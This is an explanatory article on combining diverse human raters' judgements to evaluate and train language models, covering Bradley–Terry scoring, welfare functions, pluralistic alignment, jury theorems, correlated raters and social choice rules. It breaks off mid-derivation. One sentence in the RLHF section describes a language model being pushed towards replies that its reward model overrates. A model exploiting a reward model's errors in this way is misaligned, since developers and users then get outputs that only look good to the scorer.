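# Combining the judgements of diverse human raters to evaluate language models

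## From individual ratings to a verdict about a model

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to whatever text a person gives it. Anyone can check some replies, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to run. Many others can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up whether a letter of apology is tactful enough or an answer about immigration is fair, so developers and researchers ask people to judge them. They show a person an item (a prompt with one reply, or with two replies to choose between) and record the judgement. They repeat this with other people and items, then reduce the results to a statement such as "this model is better than that one".

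Raters often disagree, so whoever combines their judgements has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many judgements into one score, label, ranking or distribution. They also have to choose a target population, the people whose view the result is meant to represent. Either choice can change the verdict, and developers often make both without much discussion.

### Who rates, and in what form

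Raters, whom researchers also call annotators, labellers, voters or jurors, are people who judge a model's output by a score, a label or a choice. Many are paid. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). Academic researchers tend to hire from online panels such as Prolific. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), a study of programming style, 73 people with a background in software judged pairs of code snippets, with three people judging each pair.

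Ordinary users are the other large source of ratings. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions, but nobody controls the quality of what they enter. They take the two replies from different models, or different versions of one model, estimate each user's reliability from that user's choices, and filter the labels accordingly. The best-known venue for user ratings is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes before seeing the models' names.

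Judgements can take several forms. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), raters scored single replies from 1 to 5, with 25 scores per reply, and in a separate task marked a strong or weak preference between two replies. The code study used a six-point scale from a strong preference for one snippet to a strong preference for the other. Raters may also rank several replies, write a critique, or attach a label, such as whether a reply breaks a given rule. Paired comparisons remain common because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they are simple and fit easily into statistical models of choice.

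Another reason to have raters compare pairs of replies is that scores depend on each rater's own standard. A score does carry more information than a choice, since it records how good a reply is, not just which reply is better. But *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that raters use a scale of 0 to 100 differently, so pooling their scores produces an average rater who matches no actual one.

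The private standard also changes over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie, or declare both replies bad. Chen and colleagues model a voter as choosing "both are bad" when $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the qualities the voter perceives in the two replies and $r$ is a threshold. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the mean share was 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

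Changes in who voted cannot fully explain the rise, because the same voters also grew harsher, at least to the extent that the network addresses the site uses to tell voters apart each identify one person. Harder questions might explain some of it. The log contains no prompt text to check this directly, but the rise remains after controlling for language, difficulty tags and type of conversation. Whatever the causes, "bad" meant something different in 2024 than in 2023, while the meaning of "better than" stayed fairly stable.

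### What the ratings feed

One use of ratings is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a method of scoring. When a benchmark has no answer key, ratings have to serve as one. Makers of such datasets have begun to collect several people's answers to the same prompt, without which disagreement would not be visible. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

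Leaderboards rank models against one another. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven more than the next model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears. Companies can also test unreleased models there under code names and receive conversation data from those tests to improve their models, so the ratings on a public leaderboard can influence how models are developed.

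Developers also use ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a second network, called a reward model, to score replies to prompts in a way that agrees with the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) warns that this adjustment pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model overrates, including kinds of reply that no rater ever saw. An error that is small on average over the rated pairs can therefore become a large one in the finished model.

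### The Bradley–Terry model

Leaderboards and reward models commonly share one piece of mathematics, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

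Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding a hundred points to every reply's score changes none of them. The scores therefore can't show whether both replies were excellent or both were dreadful.

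A leaderboard gives scores to whole models instead of single replies. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks models this way, using a method that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If Arena's points work like chess points, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, then the first-place model's seven-point lead means it wins about 51% of its comparisons with the second-place model.

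The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable. It gives each reply one score that applies to everybody and, as Liu and colleagues point out, treats every rater's choice as coming from the same underlying mechanism. If 60% of raters choose reply A over reply B, the formula treats every rater as having a 60% chance of choosing A. But perhaps 60% of people would always choose A and the other 40% would always choose B. If each person votes once, both populations produce the same data and the same scores, although in the second a large minority gets a reply it reliably dislikes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to determine how their preferences are distributed, and rankings of three or more replies are necessary. Scores also cannot reproduce a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

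A common fix gives each rater a number $\beta$ that multiplies the difference in scores. A rater with a high $\beta$ follows the shared ranking closely, and one with a $\beta$ near zero is treated as guessing. This accounts for carelessness but not for people wanting different things, because everyone with a positive $\beta$ still has the same ranking. A careful rater with unusual values therefore gets a low $\beta$, just as a careless one does.

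More votes don't help with this either. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the site's leaderboards, gives every score a 95% confidence interval. In LMArena's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. That interval reflects how much the score could vary with a different sample of votes, and it would be just as narrow if the voters were sharply divided.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

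Suppose ten raters score two replies from 1 to 5. Reply A gets six 5s and four 1s, and Reply B gets four 4s and six 3s. Reply A might be a joke that most of the raters love and the rest find offensive, while Reply B might be a duller joke.

| Aggregation rule | Reply A | Reply B | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.4 | 3.4 | neither |
| Raters who give 4 or more | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | A |
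| Raters who prefer it to the other | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | A |
| Geometric mean | 2.63 | 3.37 | B |
| Score from the least satisfied rater | 1 | 3 | B |

If 4 or more counts as acceptable, a majority accepts A and a majority rejects B. Someone who worries about the unhappiest rater will choose B. The third row assumes that each rater would choose the reply they scored higher. The six who gave A a 5 therefore prefer A, because B has no 5s, and the other four prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices puts A ahead by $\ln(6/4) \approx 0.41$. The choices don't record how strongly each rater preferred one reply, although A's supporters scored it only one or two points above B and its opponents scored it two or three points below.

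Nothing in the twenty scores settles which row of the table to use. That takes a view about what the scores are for.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed that evaluators make this choice in the open. In what they call a jury-pluralistic benchmark, the evaluator first picks a jury, then measures or models each juror separately as a function $j_i(x, y)$ from a prompt and a reply to a number, and only then combines the numbers through a stated welfare function. One family of such functions is

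$$w_\alpha = \Big[\,\big(j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + j_n^{1-\alpha}\big) / n\,\Big]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

with the geometric mean filling the gap at $\alpha = 1$. The number $\alpha$ expresses aversion to inequality. At zero the function is the ordinary mean; as $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst-off juror counts. In the example, A and B tie at zero, and any $\alpha$ above zero, however small, favours B. Sorensen and colleagues also allow a threshold, which turns each juror's number into a plain yes or no and gives the second row of the table.

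The scheme needs a lot of data on every juror. It also needs a 4 from one person to mean roughly the same as a 4 from another, and the evidence on how raters use scales gives some reason to doubt that. Its merit is that it makes the trade-off between jurors explicit, so others can object to it.

### What a model should do with disagreement, and whose

The same paper introduced three terms for what a model itself might do when people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

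Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep things as they are. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly leads to false balance.

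Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as one that prioritises access for people with limited mobility. Distributional pluralism is the ability to give answers in the proportions that a population favours them. If 50% of people favour the first answer, 30% the second and 20% the third, the model should give them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but rather unhelpful in customer support, where a company wants the same answer every time.

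Wu and Bodhwani argue that none of these aims is complete until one says whose preferences count. They cross the three aims with three kinds of human reference: an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by attributes such as age or religion. The references are connected by simple arithmetic. If $K$ groups do not overlap and together cover everybody, the share of the population that gives answer $y$ to question $x$ is

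$$P(y \mid x) = w_1 P_1(y \mid x) + w_2 P_2(y \mid x) + \cdots + w_K P_K(y \mid x),$$

where $w_1$ is the first group's share of the population, $P_1(y \mid x)$ is the share of that group giving the answer, and so on for the others.

A model can match a population's overall choices while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other choosing option A, so that half the population chooses it. A model that swaps the two percentages is wrong about both groups but still matches the overall share exactly. The overall share also depends on the groups' relative sizes. If the first group made up 70% of the population, it would be 62%, even with the same percentages within each group.

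Some evaluators already use rater groups and weights when ranking models. For its leaderboard, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties, added adjustments for each rater's age, ethnicity and political group, and weighted the results to match the census, a step statisticians call poststratification. Dividing raters more finely leaves fewer people in each group, so finer groups are not automatically better.

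### Five views of what a rating is

The choice of rule and population usually reflects a view, often unstated, of what a rating is. If ratings are evidence of a correct answer, then the raters who favour A and those who don't cannot all be right, and the jury theorems give conditions under which the majority probably is. If ratings are preferences, the task is to serve people as well as possible on average, and rules such as the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average rate of winning, are different ways to do that. People who regard ratings as votes want every sufficiently large group to get its share of the outcome, even when a majority would outvote it each time. Others hold that the six-to-four split is itself the finding, and that any single number loses it. Still others regard a first reaction as raw opinion, and want raters to exchange reasons before anyone records a judgement.

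These views differ on three practical questions: who the raters are and whom they can represent, how many raters each item needs, and whether language models can replace some or all of them.

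## Ratings as evidence of a correct answer: the jury theorems

Suppose a model writes that a certain bridge opened in 1932, and nine raters check the date. Six call it wrong and three call it right. The bridge either opened in 1932 or it didn't, so some of the raters are mistaken, and the votes are evidence about which ones. It would therefore be odd to treat the three as a group whose view deserves a third of the outcome.

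Much rating work is like this. Raters check whether a program has a bug, whether a summary adds something its source lacks, or whether a reply breaks a written rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the standard of correctness only has to be independent of who votes and how the votes are combined. A society can construct the standard itself, as long as it does so before the vote. A developer's rulebook therefore qualifies, at least where its wording settles the case.

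For questions of this kind, the view that raters are fallible witnesses has strong advantages. It explains their disagreement by the fact that people make mistakes, which everyone already accepts, and it needs no theory about their differing values. It makes aggregation rules testable, since one rule is better than another if it finds the right answer more often. It also gives a reason to hire many ordinary raters, because under the right conditions a large group can be almost certain to get the answer right even if each member is only slightly better than a coin toss.

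### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. An item has two possible answers, one of them correct. Every rater has the same competence $p$, meaning the probability of giving the correct answer, and $p$ is above one half. The raters are also independent: one rater's being right tells nothing about whether another is. If an odd number $n$ of them vote, the probability that the majority is right is

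$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ raters are right, and the sum runs over every $k$ large enough to be a majority. Condorcet's theorem is that $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1. With a competence of 0.6, a single rater is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 raters about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters about 98% of the time.

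Proving that the majority's probability of being correct rises at every step takes some combinatorics, but that it approaches 1 follows from the law of large numbers. Each rater is independently correct with probability $p$, so as raters are added, the share who are correct settles near $p$. Since $p$ is above one half, a share close to $p$ is a majority.

When $p$ is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. With a competence of 0.4, the majority of 11 raters is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%. So the theorem gives no general reason to trust crowds, because majority voting amplifies the individuals' tendency to be right or wrong.

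The number of raters needed depends heavily on their competence. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a standard bound, which is that a majority of $n$ raters with competence $p$ is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. Halving a rater's margin over chance from 0.10 to 0.05 therefore quadruples the number of raters needed for the same guarantee. At a competence of 0.55, the bound guarantees an error below one in a thousand with about 1,400 votes, although the number actually required is closer to 950.

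Versions of the theorem also cover rating forms with more than two options. With several labels, the most popular label is almost surely correct in a large enough crowd if each rater is more likely to choose the correct label than any particular wrong one, even if each rater's competence is below one half. For ordered grades, such as scores from 1 to 5, the philosopher Michael Morreau proved a similar result about the median grade in 2021. It requires a rater's bias (the difference between the chances of grading too high and too low) to be smaller than the chance of grading correctly. This is demanding for a reply whose correct grade is 5, because raters can only err by grading too low.

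### Why working separately does not make raters independent

Raters often work without seeing one another's answers, so they don't influence each other. But the theorem requires their answers to be statistically independent, and the answers of two people who have never met can still be dependent if something else influences them both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes of dependence between voters' errors: shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. All three are common among raters of language models. They read the same reply, and if it cites an invented court case in polished legal prose, an error that one rater makes will probably be repeated by the next. They work from the same guidelines, including any ambiguous examples, and may check the reply against the same search result. One rater's error is therefore evidence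 that the item is misleading and that the other raters were wrong too.

Sometimes the common cause is an adviser. For example, every rater might have access to the same chatbot, copy its verdict with probability $\pi$, and otherwise judge alone. Voting theorists call such a source an opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the opinion leader is exactly as competent as the raters, the correlation between any two raters' results is $\pi^2$.

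Suppose each rater copies a chatbot's answer with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judges alone, with probability $p$ of being right. When the chatbot is wrong, the expected share of raters who are right is $(1-\pi)p$, so a large crowd can outvote it only if $(1-\pi)p$ is above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann state the same limit as $\pi < 1 - 1/(2p)$ in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*. If $p$ is 0.6, the limit is one sixth. When raters copy the chatbot 10% of the time, 54% of them are still right when it is wrong, and a big enough crowd outvotes it. When they copy it 30% of the time, only 42% are right, and the crowd errs every time the chatbot does. If the chatbot is also right 60% of the time, ten thousand such raters are right 60% of the time, no more often than a single rater, even though the correlation between any two raters' votes is only 0.09.

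Dependence doesn't always ruin a vote, though. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that labelled speakers at city council meetings, all built on one model but shown different examples. Only 24% to 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, yet their majority was right 87.7% of the time, better than any of the three alone. Shared causes ruin a vote when they turn most of the voters against the truth, not when they merely make some items harder.

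### Holding the circumstances fixed

The conditional jury theorem is one way to repair Condorcet's theorem. It requires raters to be independent only given some facts about the case, $x$, but their competence must be above one half for every possible value of $x$. Under these conditions, larger panels do better and their accuracy approaches 1, as Condorcet concluded.

Most authors take $x$ to be the correct answer. That already makes the competence condition much stricter than it looks, especially for safety ratings. Suppose one reply in a hundred breaks a rule, and raters catch 40% of the breaches and correctly clear 99% of the other replies. Overall, they are right 98.4% of the time. But on a reply that breaks the rule, each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority of a large panel will miss almost every breach.

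Majority rule fails here even though the votes distinguish breaches from innocent replies. With a large panel, about 40% of raters object to a real breach and about 1% object to an innocent reply, so a majority rule would miss the breach, but a threshold of 20% would separate the two almost perfectly. Dietrich and Spiekermann report more generally that the best rule for independent voters may require more or less than half the votes. A simple majority is best when voters are equally competent and the two options are symmetric, but a rare breach is not symmetric with its absence.

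The other common causes create a more serious problem. Independence is believable only if $x$ includes the invented court case, the ambiguous guideline and whatever else affects several raters at once. But then $x$ describes one particular item, including whatever makes it misleading, and raters who are competent on average across all items may well be wrong more often than right on that one.

Competence is plausible only when $x$ contains little, and independence only when it contains a lot. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that no choice of $x$ justifies both conditions at once, except perhaps in unusual cases.

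Designers of rating tasks can try to imitate one such case, in which each rater gathers fresh evidence. Each additional rater then adds new information instead of another reading of the same information. Ten people who each run a program on test inputs they chose themselves come closer to Condorcet's assumptions than ten people who read the same code and give an opinion. Their errors still share some causes, such as a bug that appears only on a type of computer none of them has.

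### Crowds that are better but not infallible

To address this problem, Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (2013) keeps the assumption of independence given all the common causes, but lets competence fall below one half on some items. It requires only that competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, competence must be 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as often as 0.1. Under these assumptions, larger panels are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the share of items on which raters are more often right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance.

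If raters have a competence of 0.7 on 90% of items and 0.2 on the remaining 10%, a huge panel will be right on the 90% and wrong on the 10%. Recruiting more raters of the same kind will never correct those errors, since each new rater is also likely to be wrong on those items.

Strictly, these raters violate the condition, because no items at 0.8 balance the ones at 0.2. The ceiling is still correct, because Aksu proves that the error of a growing panel approaches the share of cases with competence below one half, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like (as long as competence is never exactly one half). However, without the condition, accuracy is not guaranteed to rise on the way to the ceiling. It does rise in this example, but a comparison of four imaginary kinds of rater, each right on 65% of items when working alone, shows that it need not.

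| Competence | Correlation | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 on every item | 0 | 65% | 85% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.95 on 20% of items, 0.575 on the rest | 0.10 | 65% | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.7 on 90% of items, 0.2 on the rest | 0.10 | 65% | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9 on half the items, 0.4 on the rest | 0.27 | 65% | 62% | 51% | 50% |

In the bottom row, 101 raters do much worse than one, because a single rater sometimes gets a hard item right and the group almost never does. An employer who tested these raters one at a time could not distinguish them from those in the top row.

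We therefore mainly need to find out whether real raters resemble the top or the bottom of the table, which their average accuracy does not show. This requires having several raters judge each of a set of items with known answers, including some that are deliberately misleading. The theorems also don't help when raters have no evidence to judge by. For example, if a reply describes the contents of a letter that no longer exists, raters can only guess whether it is correct, and adding more of them does not help.

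### What correlated raters are worth

Statisticians have a convenient way to express the cost of correlation. Score each rater 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that score. If $n$ raters are independent, the share of them who are right has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair has correlation $r$, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big).$$

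The effective number of votes is the number of independent raters who would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

When correlations differ from pair to pair, $r$ is their mean. At a correlation of 0.05, which most people would call negligible, 100 raters count as about 17 independent raters, and 1,000 count as just under 20. The effective number can't exceed $1/r$, which is 20 in this case, however many raters are added.

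Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to people, using three collections of language puzzles in which each puzzle had been labelled by 100 annotators. In two collections, the annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the third, they chose between two explanations of a short story. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent ones. Those figures imply correlations between 0.08 and 0.16, so on these puzzles even an unlimited number of annotators would be equivalent to only about 6 to 12 independent ones.

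Kohli took the majority label of the 100 annotators as the correct answer. This is reasonable when nothing better exists, but it counts the majority as correct on every item. The estimates therefore show how unevenly difficulty was spread over the items, but they cannot show how often an item misled nearly all the annotators.

The effective number should not be used in Condorcet's formula, because it describes the variance of an average, and majority accuracy depends on more than that. A panel of 100 correlated raters with an effective number of 17 need not have the same majority accuracy as 17 independent raters. The middle rows of the table above have the same competence and the same correlation, so an unlimited panel of either kind has an effective number of about 10. A majority of eleven independent raters of that competence would be right 85% of the time, but the actual panels are right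 100% and 90% of the time. In the first panel, the shared causes only make raters less reliable, while in the second they sometimes lead most raters to the wrong answer.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by language models, makes the same point for a panel of three. How often each pair is right together does not determine the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how often all three are right. To get a definite answer, the paper assumes that competence varies from case to case according to a beta distribution. Accuracy then falls steadily as correlation rises, though under a different assumption it might not. The effective number of votes is therefore a useful warning sign for a majority verdict, whereas it is exactly the right measure for a mean score.

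### Weighting raters by their reliability

Condorcet assumed that all voters were equally competent. Real raters differ, so adding raters can make the majority vote less accurate even if each of them is better than chance, because less accurate newcomers may outvote the more accurate raters already on the panel. If the newcomers' competence falls towards one half quickly enough, the accuracy of the growing panel can fall to that of a coin toss. Drawing raters at random from a large pool avoids this, since a larger panel is then no worse on average than a smaller one.

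The other remedy is to give better raters more weight. When raters are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the ideal weight for a rater of competence $p$:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rater with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and a rater with a competence of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. The first rater should therefore outvote five raters of the second kind, but not six. A rater with a competence of one half gets a weight of zero, and one who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, so their votes count as evidence for the opposite answer.

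All this assumes that the raters' competences are known. They are easy to estimate with an answer key for some of the items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without one. Their method was intended for medical records, where several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and the true answer is unavailable.

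Their method gives each rater a table of error rates: how often the rater gives label $l$ when the truth is $j$. A common way to start is to treat the majority's answer to each item as the truth. From these provisional truths one estimates every rater's table, and from the tables one recalculates how probable each answer is for each item:

$$P(\text{truth} = j \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; q_j \times e_1(l_1 \mid j) \times e_2(l_2 \mid j) \times \cdots \times e_n(l_n \mid j).$$

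Here $q_j$ is how common answer $j$ is overall, and $e_i(l_i \mid j)$ is the chance that rater $i$ gives label $l_i$ if the true answer is $j$. The procedure uses the new probabilities to update the tables, then uses those tables to update the probabilities, and repeats until nothing changes. Dawid and Skene call it slow but sure. It is good at finding raters who click at random or confuse two particular labels.

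Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. When a group of raters shares a perspective, the method can rate the wrong people as unreliable. Suppose ten raters check 100 replies for insults. Sixty are plainly harmless, 20 are plainly insulting, and 20 contain a coded slur that only three of the raters recognise, because people have used it on them. The initial majority vote labels those last 20 harmless. The three raters then seem to raise false alarms on a quarter of the harmless replies, while the other seven seem never to err. The next round produces the same labels with complete certainty, so the procedure stops, with the seven rated perfect and the three unreliable.

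If seven raters had known the slur and three hadn't, the same procedure would again have judged the seven reliable, and it would have labelled the slur insulting. It infers the truth only from the pattern of agreement, so it treats consistent dissent as consistent error. The rater-specific multiplier in the Bradley–Terry model has the same weakness, but the weakness does more damage here, because there is supposed to be a right answer and the method moves away from it. The method also doesn't reliably help when raters share errors for more ordinary reasons. In one of Kohli's tests, with language models as the judges, it was right on 70.7% of items, while a simple majority vote was right on 72.0%.

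Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, studies a method in which voters weight themselves by choosing whether to vote. They practise on a series of tasks, learn after each whether they were right, and vote on the final task only if they are confident enough in their own reliability. Karge proves a lower bound on the group's chance of success and shows that a large enough group is almost surely right. The proof assumes that voters judge independently. The practice tasks also need an answer key, and if the seven raters wrote it, the other three would be marked wrong on every coded slur.

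### Disagreement when everyone is competent

It is easy to read a split vote as a sign that the question has no right answer, or that the panel has failed. Neither follows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how often disagreement appears in a panel that satisfies all of Condorcet's conditions. They had people consulting several AI systems in mind, but the mathematics is the same for human raters. They count a split as visible if each side has at least two votes. With $q = 1 - p$, its probability is

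$$P_{\text{split}} = 1 - p^{\,n-1}(nq + p) - q^{\,n-1}(np + q).$$

The subtracted terms are the chances that everyone, or everyone but one, is right or wrong. For 20 advisers with an accuracy of 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but a visible split appears about 61% of the time. A split is more common than a correct majority with 14 or more advisers at an accuracy of 0.7, and with 6 or more at 0.6, but never at 0.8 or above.

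A narrow majority still warrants some caution. Fourteen advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 have a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but when they split 8 to 6, the eight are right with a probability of only 84.5%. In this model, the odds that the majority is right are $(p/q)$ raised to the power of its lead, so an 8 to 6 split is exactly as strong evidence as a 2 to 0 split.

The evidence view is compatible with a good deal of disagreement, but only up to a point. As the panel grows, the share of raters who dissent should settle near the error rate. If 100 independent raters are each right 90% of the time, about 10 should dissent, give or take a few. If 40 do, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and either the item is much harder than usual or the raters are answering different questions. Most datasets have too few raters per item to distinguish chance disagreement from these other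 causes.

When independent, competent raters all agree, they are almost certainly right, but raters can also agree because they share a blind spot. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated panels visibly split less often than independent ones. A panel with unusually high agreement may therefore provide weaker evidence of a correct answer than one with more disagreement.

### Why ask the public, and is there a fact to find?

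Philosophers have used the jury theorems to argue that the public should decide how AI systems behave, because a large public is likely to find the right norms. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) raises two objections to this argument.

The theorem also applies to experts. If a large group of moderately competent people is reliable, a smaller group of experts should be equally reliable. For example, 11 raters with a competence of 0.7 have a correct majority about 92% of the time, and around 49 raters with a competence of 0.6 are needed to match them.

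The best reply is that we may not be able to identify the experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund argues that even if some people judge political matters better, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and those left out could fairly object to being ruled by them. Experts also tend to have had the same teachers and read the same books. If the members of a field share a blind spot, it limits how accurate their vote can be, however many of them take part. A more mixed panel may have a higher limit even if its members are individually less accurate.

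This reply is strong for political and moral questions but rather weak for much of what raters do. An employer can test whether someone can find bugs by using code whose bugs are known. Where such tests exist, the objection is correct, and it makes sense to hire the people who pass. The view that ratings are evidence is consistent with this, but it gives no support to asking a representative public about questions on which some people demonstrably know more, unless the public's mistakes differ from the experts' in a useful way.

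Steingrüber and Baum's other, more fundamental objection is that the theorem presupposes a fact about which answer is correct. But people want to settle the norms for AI democratically largely because they are unsure what is right, and unsure even whether there is a single right answer. If that uncertainty is the reason for voting, a theorem that assumes there is a correct answer is an awkward justification for the vote.

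Defenders can say that being unsure whether a question has a correct answer is different from denying that it has one. If it has one, a competent majority will probably find it, and if it doesn't, no procedure could have done better at finding it. That is true, but it does little to reassure a minority that loses the vote. If there is no correct answer, the minority was outvoted but not mistaken, so fairness is a better guide than accuracy.

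Whether the jury theorems apply to ratings depends partly on how the question is worded. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" asks for a judgement that could be true or false. Questions on rating forms differ in the same way. "Does this reply break rule 4?" has a correct answer if rule 4 is clear. "Which reply is better?" may be a question about accuracy to one rater and about tone to another, and no theorem can correct for voters understanding the question differently. Splitting it into narrower questions, some factual and some not, would at least show which answers the theorems can help with.

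When raters are asked "Which reply do you prefer?", each reports a fact about themselves, which they usually know fairly well. Jury theorems for this case show conditions under which a majority vote is likely to find the reply that really suits most people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this standard only counts how many people an option suits, and how much it suits them may also matter. A reply that slightly pleases six raters and badly offends four could count as the correct answer.

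## Ratings as preferences: what serves people best on average

Two parents each ask a language model for a bedtime story. One wants a dragon in it, and the other wants nothing that could give a six-year-old nightmares. If they rate the same two stories and disagree, neither is mistaken, and polling more parents would not show otherwise. Whichever kind of story the model writes by default will suit some families better than others.

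On this view, a rating is evidence of how well a reply serves the person who gives it. Let $u_i(y)$ be the utility of reply $y$ to person $i$, or how good the reply is for that person on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer should then look for the replies with the highest average utility. Averaging counts everyone equally and, unlike a majority vote, lets strong preferences outweigh weak ones. It can therefore rank a reply low when it slightly pleases six raters and badly offends four, a case the jury theorems handle poorly.

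The economist John Harsanyi formally defended this view in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents it, his theorem assumes that each person chooses between gambles as if maximising expected utility, that society does the same and treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The only rule that meets these conditions is to add up people's utilities, which ranks options the same way as averaging them when the population is fixed.

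Most raters, though, report only which of two replies they prefer, and not by how much.

### How a single set of scores ranks the options

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that training on conflicting feedback already aggregates preferences, but opaquely. It recommends that developers draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

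Their example has 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so the majorities form a cycle. Three well-known voting rules produce three different winners. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. Under the Borda count, C wins.

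A cleverer rule would not remove the need for this choice. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that one person dictates the result under any rule that meets three conditions: it turns every possible set of rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, and it orders each pair of options based only on how people rank those two.

A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's choices has in effect picked the Borda count. An option's Borda score, its average win rate, is

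$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z),$$

where $m$ is the number of options and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who choose $y$ over $z$. In the example, C wins 15 of 23 votes against A and 10 of 23 against B, an average of 54%. B averages 52% and A 43%.

The proof is short. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often and the model can give each option any score. At the best-fitting scores, moving a single score up or down no longer improves the fit, and this condition works out as

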